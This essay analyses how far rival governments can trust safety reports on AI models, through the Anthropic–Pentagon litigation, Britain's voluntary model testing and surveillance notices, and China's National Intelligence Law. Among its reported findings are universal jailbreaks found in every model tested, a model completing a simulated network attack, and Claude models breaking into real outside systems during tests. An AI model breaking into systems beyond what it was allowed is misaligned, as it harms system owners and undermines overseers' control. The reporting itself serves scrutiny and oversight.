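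The 2023 reporting duty depended on who was president, and it lasted less than 15 months. A president could restore it without a new AI law as long as the Act is in force, and a successor could cancel it again. Title I and section 705 also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them. A rival that based its trust on these reports could lose them after an election. While the power is unused, it adds nothing to *a*, the chance of detection.

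### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic learned from Hegseth's designations what would happen if it refused, but the designations did not compel it to hand over anything. Hegseth had used two statutes that send disputes to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue in both California and Washington.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
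| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who could pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Notice to the company | None required by the statute | Required beforehand, but officials can delay it if the need is urgent |
| Decision | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, 2–1 for the government (No. 26-1049) |
| Why Hegseth acted, in the court's view | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

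In the Northern District of California, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 because it was concerned about attacks on military networks through a globalized supply chain. She set aside the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

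The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk. Built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

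The judges disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently, and a domestic supplier in a contract dispute is harder to call "an adversary" than "any person". They also saw the same events differently. In the California case, the government's briefs relied on Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the department's use of Claude in the overseas operation.

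One can argue for the government without assuming that Anthropic is hostile. In a statement published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only brief on the government's side in Washington, its Joel Thayer argued that a company may turn down military business but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Endrias and Rozenshtein agreed that a military has good reason to worry about a vendor that can restrict uses in the middle of a war, but they pointed out that the Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from a competitor. Section 4713 supports their reply because it requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

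The two rulings leave Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain but able to sell to the rest of the government. The first round of court orders had the same effect in April, when the trade news site MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

Neither case is finished. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably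 grant it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit put the government's appeal of Lin's March preliminary order on hold until the Washington case was decided, and the appeal was still open in October.

### What a foreign government could infer

A foreign official could take the dispute as proof that American AI companies can defy their government in public. Anthropic turned down the defence secretary, sued him in two courts and won in one. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed supporting briefs in both cases. This is hard to reconcile with the view that private firms are simply an extension of the state.

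The California case also exposed a weak claim in a Pentagon memorandum of March 2, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Lin wrote that the government had backed away from the claim by August. The prospect of such scrutiny should raise *c*, the chance that the government admits a violation, but this correction took almost six months and came only because the company sued.

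The same official could conclude instead that the US government punishes refusal. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other developers can see this, and the D.C. Circuit's decision makes the threat more credible. CCIA, a computer industry trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. If the full court overturns the ruling, refusing will look less dangerous to the next company.

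One company's refusal also does little to limit what the US military can do. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the day after the designation. OpenAI said that its contract had similar limits, though Endrias and Rozenshtein noted a debate about whether those limits amount to much more than "all lawful use". If five developers could supply a suitable model, and each independently refused an unrestricted contract half the time, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. If each refused 80% of the time, the Pentagon would still find a supplier about two-thirds of the time.

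News reports that Lin cited in her order indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by April. A Chinese planner would therefore be wrong to leave Anthropic's models out of an estimate of American capabilities because of the blacklist.

The two disputed restrictions would have done little to reassure China in any case. One protected Americans from surveillance and the other covered autonomous weapons, but the contract allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence work. Anthropic also could not have confirmed that the Pentagon was complying, because it cannot see military users' prompts. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation, the Pentagon listed the question among its reasons for distrusting the company.

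Chinese readers could follow at least part of the dispute. *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation and that Anthropic had already won in another court. The article was ordinary court news and is poor evidence of what Chinese officials think. Officials who view private firms as Chinese military researchers did after AlphaGo could give more weight to Hegseth's ultimatum than to Anthropic's lawsuit.

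## Britain's voluntary model testing and its surveillance law

Britain, like the United States, has no law that makes AI companies submit new models for safety testing. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on the developers' consent, much as CAISI does. Because most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies, Britain sometimes has to ask the US government as well. It can, however, compel access for intelligence purposes. Under a 2016 surveillance law, ministers can secretly order a communications company to keep its users' data accessible to the police and intelligence services.

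### What the companies agreed to

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company units, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, backed a statement on testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognized the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release. No company committed to handing over a particular model. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but is not among the testing statement's participants.

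The governments also planned to share test results with other countries where a model "will be deployed", if they could do so safely and securely. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so this promise would give Beijing little claim to their models' results.

Britain later signed a memorandum with each of three leading developers. Unlike CAISI's agreements, these are public: the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

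| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 14, 2025 | July 21, 2025 | December 11, 2025 |
| Work with the institute | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | "May include" a new programme for sharing technical information | More information exchange and joint research |
| Access to unreleased models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, without specifying whether before release |
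| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding |

The three memoranda mostly cover other subjects, such as public services, data centers and scientific research. The department that signed them was responsible for the institute but also wanted the companies to invest in Britain, which gave it a reason not to press them too hard. The memoranda do not affect any binding agreements between the parties, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies accepted firmer terms elsewhere.

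The institute has received more than it was promised in the memoranda. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote for Google DeepMind that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The new partnership also gives researchers access to some of the company's proprietary models and data. The institute could learn things from this access that it would not learn from testing a finished model, but the company decides what to share.

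### What the institute has found

The institute has more than 100 technical specialists and publishes much of its work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reports that its testers found universal jailbreaks, ways to get around a model's safeguards that work for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. These jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. One model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

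The AI Security Institute also tests Chinese models. It reports on its website that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and the institute did not need the developers' permission to test them.

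Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, and British government testers had reported a separate one. Disclosures like the British one give a rival government some evidence that British testers report bad news as well as good.

In a letter of November 29, 2026, the institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). So even with full access, the institute could not certify that a much stronger model is safe.

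### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the institute lost access to new American models. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked developers to withhold them from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration reversed its request in October. The Telegraph reported the reversal on October 11, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described it as a softer stance on international safety work.

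*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. That can be long enough for a company to release a model the institute has not seen. The companies followed a request that had no evident legal force. A developer that is free to refuse the British government may find it much harder to refuse its own, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon earlier that year.

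### The law that has not come

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim but did not list an AI bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

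Ministers then delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and worried that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle was planning a broader bill for a later session of Parliament. The new bill would also address the dispute over training AI on copyrighted work.

By the autumn of 2026 the government had hardened its position, although it still had no bill to require testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In a speech at Imperial College London the same day, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but gave a reason for not starting with legislation. He argued that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little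 because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833 (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). This history supports building up the institute, but it does not explain why the institute should go without legal powers, since the factory inspectors had a law to enforce.

Politics probably explains more of the delay. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British system in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including no statutory powers for model access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. The committee also warned that voluntary cooperation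 does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services such as energy and health, may create a more limited power. The government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents on October 19. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalize those that refuse. A developer could fall within the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model and the developer counted as a critical supplier.

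Smith objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine so broad a power, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Developers had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the US, according to research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that Smith cited. A company facing intrusive inspections could hold back more releases. That threat limits what Britain can demand, though a developer that left would lose customers in a sizable market.

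The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On November 30 the government was still promising to pass the bill. How officials would use the clause depends largely on later regulations, so a rival state cannot yet tell whether they would examine models before release or only investigate attacks.

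The government is still making requests of companies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered independent evaluation by the institute. He also wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and he told MPs that these experts could work inside the laboratories (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of one evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Experts inside a laboratory would give outsiders little assurance if the company could edit their findings.

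### Secret notices and the Apple case

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs how British police and intelligence agencies intercept communications and obtain data. Under section 253, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which works as follows:

1. The minister consults the company and considers the cost and technical feasibility of the order.
2. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews the minister's decision and must approve it.
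3. The company has to maintain the means of helping when officials later arrive with a warrant. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied.
4. The company may not reveal the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission.

A notice does not itself allow anyone to read messages; that requires a separate warrant or authorization. Ministers can give notices to companies abroad. Amendments passed in 2024 bar a company that is challenging a notice from making changes that would reduce access.

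In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice the month before. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that only the user holds the keys. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple did not confirm the notice, but on February 21 it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. Users elsewhere kept it. Apple also said it had never built a back door and never would. Without Advanced Data Protection, Apple holds the keys to most British backups and can hand over their contents when the law requires it.

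American officials objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, wrote that forcing a company to open up Americans' encrypted data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy, and that Britain had not told her about the order. Trump told The Spectator that the order was something "you hear about with China".

Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused and published the parties' names and the general subject of the claim. It did not confirm the press reports about the notice. The tribunal later planned a hearing for early 2026 on assumed facts, so that the judges could decide legal questions without the government having to admit what it had ordered.

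In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But on October 1 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice, limited to British users, in early September. Apple said then that it still could not offer the feature in Britain. The Home Office neither confirms nor denies individual notices, so its public statements do not show whether the second one remains in force.

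### Could a notice reach an AI developer?

A technical capability notice could probably reach a company that runs a chatbot for people in Britain. The Act's definition of telecommunications services includes services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over a network. A communication can include signals "between a person and a thing", which seems to describe a user's exchange with a chatbot. The definition would be harder to apply to a company that only published model weights for download. No published ruling appears to have tested either case.

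Even a valid notice would be a poor tool for learning whether a model is safe. It exists to support warrants for communications and data, and test results, training plans and records of computing use are not users' communications. Its most obvious use would be to preserve access to users' conversations. Most chatbot companies can already read these, so a notice would matter most if a developer wanted to encrypt them so that it could no longer read them itself. Ministers have a wider power, the national security notice under section 252, but they cannot use it mainly to obtain what would normally need a warrant. Nothing public indicates that they have used it to study an AI model.

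The secrecy rule makes a developer's word harder to trust. Suppose a Chinese official asks an American AI company whether it has preserved British intelligence access to its users' conversations. A company that has received no notice can truthfully deny it, but one that has received a notice may not admit it and would have to lie or decline to answer. The official would therefore have trouble interpreting either a denial or a silence. The public learned of the notice to Apple from a leak. Chinese law also imposes secrecy on companies that help the state. In Britain a judge must approve a notice, and a tribunal has overruled the government on secrecy, but these safeguards reassure a foreign government only as far as it trusts British judges.

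### What Britain can say about American models

Britain's most credible claims are about what a particular model could do in the institute's tests on a particular date, and how hard its safeguards were to break at the time. Like CAISI, the institute cannot vouch for models that a developer has not submitted.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But China has reason to see Britain as an American ally first. Britain and the US belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An ally might overlook faults in American models. Beijing therefore has more reason to believe the institute when it reports flaws in those models than when it reports none, since Britain gains little by inventing flaws in the products of companies whose cooperation it needs.

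The institute could also build a record that China can check. Its testing software, Inspect, is open source, and Chinese researchers have the same DeepSeek V4-Pro model that British testers used. If the institute published enough of its method, they could repeat the tests and compare results. Matching results would show that the testers are competent and honest about Chinese models, but not that they would be as honest about American ones. The institute could do this only for tests that are safe to publish, which excludes some of the most important ones.

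The September interruption raises a harder problem, because Washington might withhold from Britain the models that would look bad. To illustrate with the formula from the first section and invented numbers, suppose half of companies violate a rule, and the US government detects half of the violations but admits only 30% of those it detects. A company with a clean American report would then be compliant about 54% of the time. If Britain tested every model that got a clean report, caught half of the remaining violations and reported them all, the figure would rise to 70%. If the US could quietly withhold the models whose violations it was hiding, the figure would rise only to about 63%. If the US government instead admitted 90% of what it found, withholding would lower the figure by only about one or two points. Washington's influence over access therefore weakens British testing most when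 the US government is dishonest, which is when a rival most needs an independent check.

As with CAISI, a public list of the models the institute receives would make it easier to notice when a company withholds one, though companies might object if the list revealed their release plans.

Passing on the underlying evidence would be harder. Britain's sharing arrangements are mostly with friendly states. Its new agreement with Canada covers information on frontier risks and possibly coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)), and it agreed to similar sharing with Australia in May (Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026)). The government has also moved to restrict international sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five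 Eyes countries, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If that restriction becomes law, Britain may learn more about American developers through the bill but be unable to show China the evidence.

Britain will have a chance to involve more countries in model testing in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and he has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Common test standards would give Chinese officials a better basis for judging a British report on an American model, but the model's owner, and in practice the White House, could still decide whether Britain was allowed to test it.

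## What China's National Intelligence Law requires of companies

China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help the country's intelligence agencies and to keep that help secret. It does not require a judge to approve the agencies' demands, whereas British ministers need a judge's approval before they can secretly order a company to keep users' data accessible. Western governments often cite the Chinese law as a reason to distrust Chinese technology firms. None of its 32 articles mentions AI, safety tests or incident reports.

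The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the National Intelligence Law on June 27, 2017, and it took effect the next day. An April 2018 amendment updated a list of departments that help resettle people who have assisted the intelligence agencies, but it did not change companies' duties. The amended version was still current in March 2026, when JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, updated its translation, *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026).

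### Duties, powers and penalties

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know of it. They must help *yifa* (依法), "according to law". This could mean that Article 7 creates no power of its own, so officials need some other provision to compel a company to act. It could also be a routine reminder to obey.

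The drafting history leaves some doubt about who the duty covers. A draft of May 16, 2017 mentioned enterprises, but the final version refers only to organizations. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, treated the change as a concession that made the duty less explicit. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national center on China, concluded that legislators dropped the draft's list to cover every kind of organization. Carlsson's reading seems more natural. Chinese officials have not claimed that companies are exempt.

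Under Article 14, agencies lawfully doing intelligence work may *yaoqiu* (要求) necessary help from organizations and citizens. The verb can mean to ask or to require. Tanner translates the phrase as "may demand", while China Justice Observer (2020), a website on Chinese law, uses "may require". The choice of translation matters less because Article 7 already obliges the recipient to help. The state security organs and the intelligence arms of the police and the military hold this power. AI regulators do not, although Article 5 requires other state bodies to cooperate with the agencies that do.

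Other articles contain more specific powers:

- Under Article 12, agencies may form cooperative relationships with organizations and individuals and commission work from them.
- Under Article 16, officers with approval and identification may enter restricted sites, question people, and read or take files and other items.
- Under Article 17, officers may use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. They must return them afterwards, pay the costs and compensate for damage.

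Article 12 provides for negotiated access, although the law is better known for compulsion. Article 16 looks the most useful for learning about an AI model, because the files it covers could include test results or records of a training run.

The law also has safeguards. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations. Officers may not exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and anyone may report abuses. But Article 16 does not specify who must approve a search, and no article gives a judge a role. Tanner noted that a company has no stated right to refuse and no procedure for suspending an improper demand while it objects. It may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves.

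Article 28 punishes obstruction. The agencies can recommend that an offender's employer take disciplinary action, or the police or state security can issue a warning or detain the offender for up to 15 days. Criminal penalties apply if the conduct amounts to a crime. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets about intelligence work. The law does not define obstruction or, as Tanner pointed out, distinguish it from merely failing to help. Fifteen days is much shorter than the year in prison that an American executive could face for willfully refusing an order under the Defense Production Act. Losing loans, licences or government customers is probably a greater threat to a large Chinese company than these penalties.

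### What companies may tell foreigners

Several other laws also oblige companies to help the state:

- The National Security Law of 2015 requires organizations to provide facilities or other assistance for security work and to support the police, state security and the military, according to China Justice Observer.
- Under the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014, organizations must answer honestly when state security investigates espionage and "may not refuse", in China Justice Observer's summary. The National Intelligence Law contains no such explicit ban on refusing.
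- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to give security agencies technical support and assistance. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, reported that US officials took this vague wording to put all Chinese companies under the government's direct orders.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when the police or state security need data to protect national security or investigate crime.

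Chinese law also restricts what a company may share with foreigners. Under the Data Security Law, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. Exporting "important data", which covers information whose leak could harm national security, generally requires a government security assessment.

Secrecy rules have also become broader. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of espionage from state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data or materials related to national security interests (US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, 2023). Carlsson says officials have also introduced a category of "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. Companies often cannot tell in advance whether an inquiry will turn up protected information, and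 Carlsson warns that this may make them unwilling to inquire thoroughly. A Chinese developer would have the same problem if a foreign evaluator asked for its training logs or the results of a dangerous-capability test.

Beijing can lift these restrictions when it wants to. For years it refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator of auditors, fully inspect the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on secrecy grounds. The companies could not open the files on their own. Congress then threatened to remove the companies from American exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and by December the regulator reported complete access for the first time.

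### The dispute over spying abroad

Most of the argument about the law concerns espionage. Tanner saw the law as a shift from defence to offence. The Counter-Espionage Law mainly requires people to help stop foreign spies, whereas the National Intelligence Law repeatedly requires them to help Chinese agencies collect intelligence. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the Financial Times that the law does not authorize spying abroad. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) dismissed Gu's article as part of an effort by Communist Party legal authorities to defend the law in foreign media.

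Each side can cite part of the text. Article 11 directs the agencies to collect intelligence on acts by foreign bodies that harm China's security, including acts they sponsor or plan with people inside the country, which sounds like counter-intelligence. But Article 10 allows the agencies to work at home and abroad by whatever methods are necessary, and Article 2 includes economic and social development among the interests that intelligence serves. Even a purely defensive reading would not reassure an American AI developer much, because Chinese officials could decide that its models threatened China's security.

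The most detailed defence of the narrow reading is a 37-page opinion by the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, commissioned it and submitted it to American regulators in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, reported four of the opinion's claims and the replies to them.

| Claim in the opinion | Reply |
|---|---|
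| No law empowers officials to demand a back door in Huawei's networks. | Lester Ross, a lawyer in Beijing, called this "disingenuous" because it avoids the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. |
| Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests. | Authorities routinely ask technology companies for data against the interests of the companies and their customers. |
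| The law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. | Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, called territory "a red herring", since the state can punish a refusal whatever the law provides. |
| Anti-terrorism and counter-espionage work have an explicit scope. | China has interpreted national security broadly enough to investigate NGO workers and Chinese employees of foreign media. |

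The claim about back doors is accurate in that the law does not mention them, but the law does not mention any other particular kind of help either, so the omission does not show that an agency could never ask for one. The territorial claim also offers Huawei's foreign customers limited reassurance. Carlsson argues that a Chinese parent company can instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate, even though foreign parents of companies in China fall outside the law. Officials can reach data stored in China even more easily, and a Chinese chatbot company may well keep its foreign users' conversations there.

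Huawei told the British parliament that the London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed the opinion. The firm thought the analysis sound but noted that it was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* objected that one of the opinion's two Chinese lawyers was a Party member and that lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment or prison. This is a good reason to discount the opinion as independent testimony, but it does not refute the legal argument. Some Chinese lawyers disagreed in public. Wang Congwei, a partner at another Beijing firm, told Yang that Huawei "cannot refuse".

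Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, objected that both firms had assumed that Chinese courts were independent. In Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* (2019), he called the courts "an arm of the state" rather than a check on it. On this view, Huawei's lawyers could be right about every clause and still be wrong about what Huawei would have to do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) similarly describes Chinese law as a tool for wielding power.

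One of Huawei's own experts came close to conceding Clarke's point. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the expert had written from a purely legal perspective, without accounting for political realities. This order from the US telecoms regulator barred carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. The FCC added that intelligence officers could simply recruit technicians or middle managers. Huawei's leaders might then sincerely but wrongly deny any cooperation.

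The FCC read the text less carefully. To show how widely the law applies, it relied heavily on *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling. The firm had read an English version literally and disclaimed any interpretation under Chinese domestic law. The FCC also cited Article 11 for the power to work abroad, which is in Article 10. These slips barely affect its main conclusion, since it thought Huawei would be open to coercion even under a more benign reading of the law.

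If Clarke is right, critics of Huawei should not put much weight on the text either. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law who founded the website China Law Translate, argues that it matters less than they suppose. Carlsson and Sinopsis, both critical of the law, agree that it mostly codified existing practice. Repealing Article 7 would therefore probably do little to free a Chinese company from pressure. But putting the duty in writing has hurt Beijing. Sinopsis notes that foreign governments can now point to a published law, where earlier they would have had to explain how the Chinese political system works or reveal classified evidence. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues that Article 7 led other countries to scrutinize Chinese companies and citizens in general.

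### Official denials and missing cases

Beijing denies that it makes companies spy abroad. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice foreign minister, accepted that organizations and citizens must assist intelligence work, but said that China "asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad. A foreign ministry spokesperson had also said that Chinese institutions do not require back doors. Both statements are easy to make whether or not they are true, and neither changes the law. China could make these assurances harder to break by amending the law to exclude foreign customers' data and letting companies challenge demands in court.

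No agency is publicly known to have invoked the National Intelligence Law against a company that refused to help. Yang found no public example of a company resisting such a request from Beijing, except by leaving the country. When asked what would happen if Huawei refused, a partner at a Chinese law firm answered that China "does not have such a litigation path". A spokesperson for the law firm Zhong Lun thought it normal for such a rare kind of case to have no published precedent.

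In the best-known case of a technology company handing over data, the journalist Shi Tao received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005 after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his emails. The case supports the view that officials did not need the 2017 law to obtain data, though it concerns a domestic investigation and not espionage abroad. Carlsson reports that China has detained several foreign professionals since the Counter-Espionage Law took effect. Those detentions show that the authorities enforce the rules on information leaving China, but reveal little about how often companies secretly provide help.

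The lack of a public case is weak evidence that agencies do not use the law, because a company that complied would have to keep the request secret and one that objected might settle the matter privately. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that the agencies use the law regularly and a 50% chance that they never do. If regular use had a 10% chance of producing a public case by now, the absence of one should lower the observer's estimate of regular use to about 47%. If that chance was 60%, the estimate should fall to about 29%.

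The higher figure might be reasonable for requests that foreign employees of Chinese companies would notice, because those employees can talk to journalists and courts in their own countries. Secret orders do leak in such places, as Britain's order to Apple did. For a request to engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou, the lower figure seems closer. In either case, the silence doesn't support the opposite claim that Chinese companies are spying.

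### Secret help is different from safety reporting

The law gives Chinese agencies a way to obtain information about an AI company, but it does not require the company to volunteer any. A developer could discover that its new model helps people make biological weapons and comply with the law without telling anyone. An agency would first have to know enough to ask. Intelligence officers might also care more about using a dangerous capability than about whether the developer had fixed it.

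Other rules, including the Cybersecurity Law, require companies to report security incidents. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners notes that official commentary describes a 2025 amendment as bringing AI into China's cybersecurity legal system. Chinese regulators also learn about AI services through compulsory registration. These powers are more relevant to safety than Article 7 is, although critics of Chinese technology cite them much less often.

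These requirements give rival states no access. Article 13 allows the intelligence agencies to cooperate with foreign counterparts, so the government can choose to share what it learns, but a company cannot safely do so by itself. A Chinese engineer who privately confirmed or contradicted an official safety report could be accused of leaking secrets. That risk weakens two of the checks that Baker and colleagues proposed, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. Beijing could authorize interviews, but a foreign inspector would then wonder whether officials had prepared the answers.

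In terms of the worked example about clean reports, the law may increase detection (*a*) if the agencies decide to look for violations, but it does not increase candour (*c*). Its secrecy duty also makes an independent check harder to arrange. A British company under a technical capability notice also has difficulty answering questions about it, but the Chinese duty covers any intelligence work an organization knows of.

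### Could Beijing bind its AI companies more easily?

Some of Beijing's harshest critics have, perhaps unintentionally, made a case that China would be a good partner for an AI agreement. The FCC quotes the law professor Jerome Cohen as saying that "there is no way Huawei can resist any order" from the Chinese state or the Party. If a company cannot refuse an order to spy, it presumably cannot refuse an order to stop a training run. The US government does not have comparable control over its developers, as its dispute with Anthropic showed.

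The National Intelligence Law would be a poor basis for ordering a company to limit its own research, because it covers help with intelligence work. Beijing would use regulation or Party pressure instead. These can succeed only after a company has already done what the authorities opposed, as happened with the ride-hailing company Didi. In June 2021 Didi listed its shares in New York although Chinese regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days they ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. Didi also left the New York exchange. With an AI model, a delay of even a few days could be too long if the developer had already published the weights.

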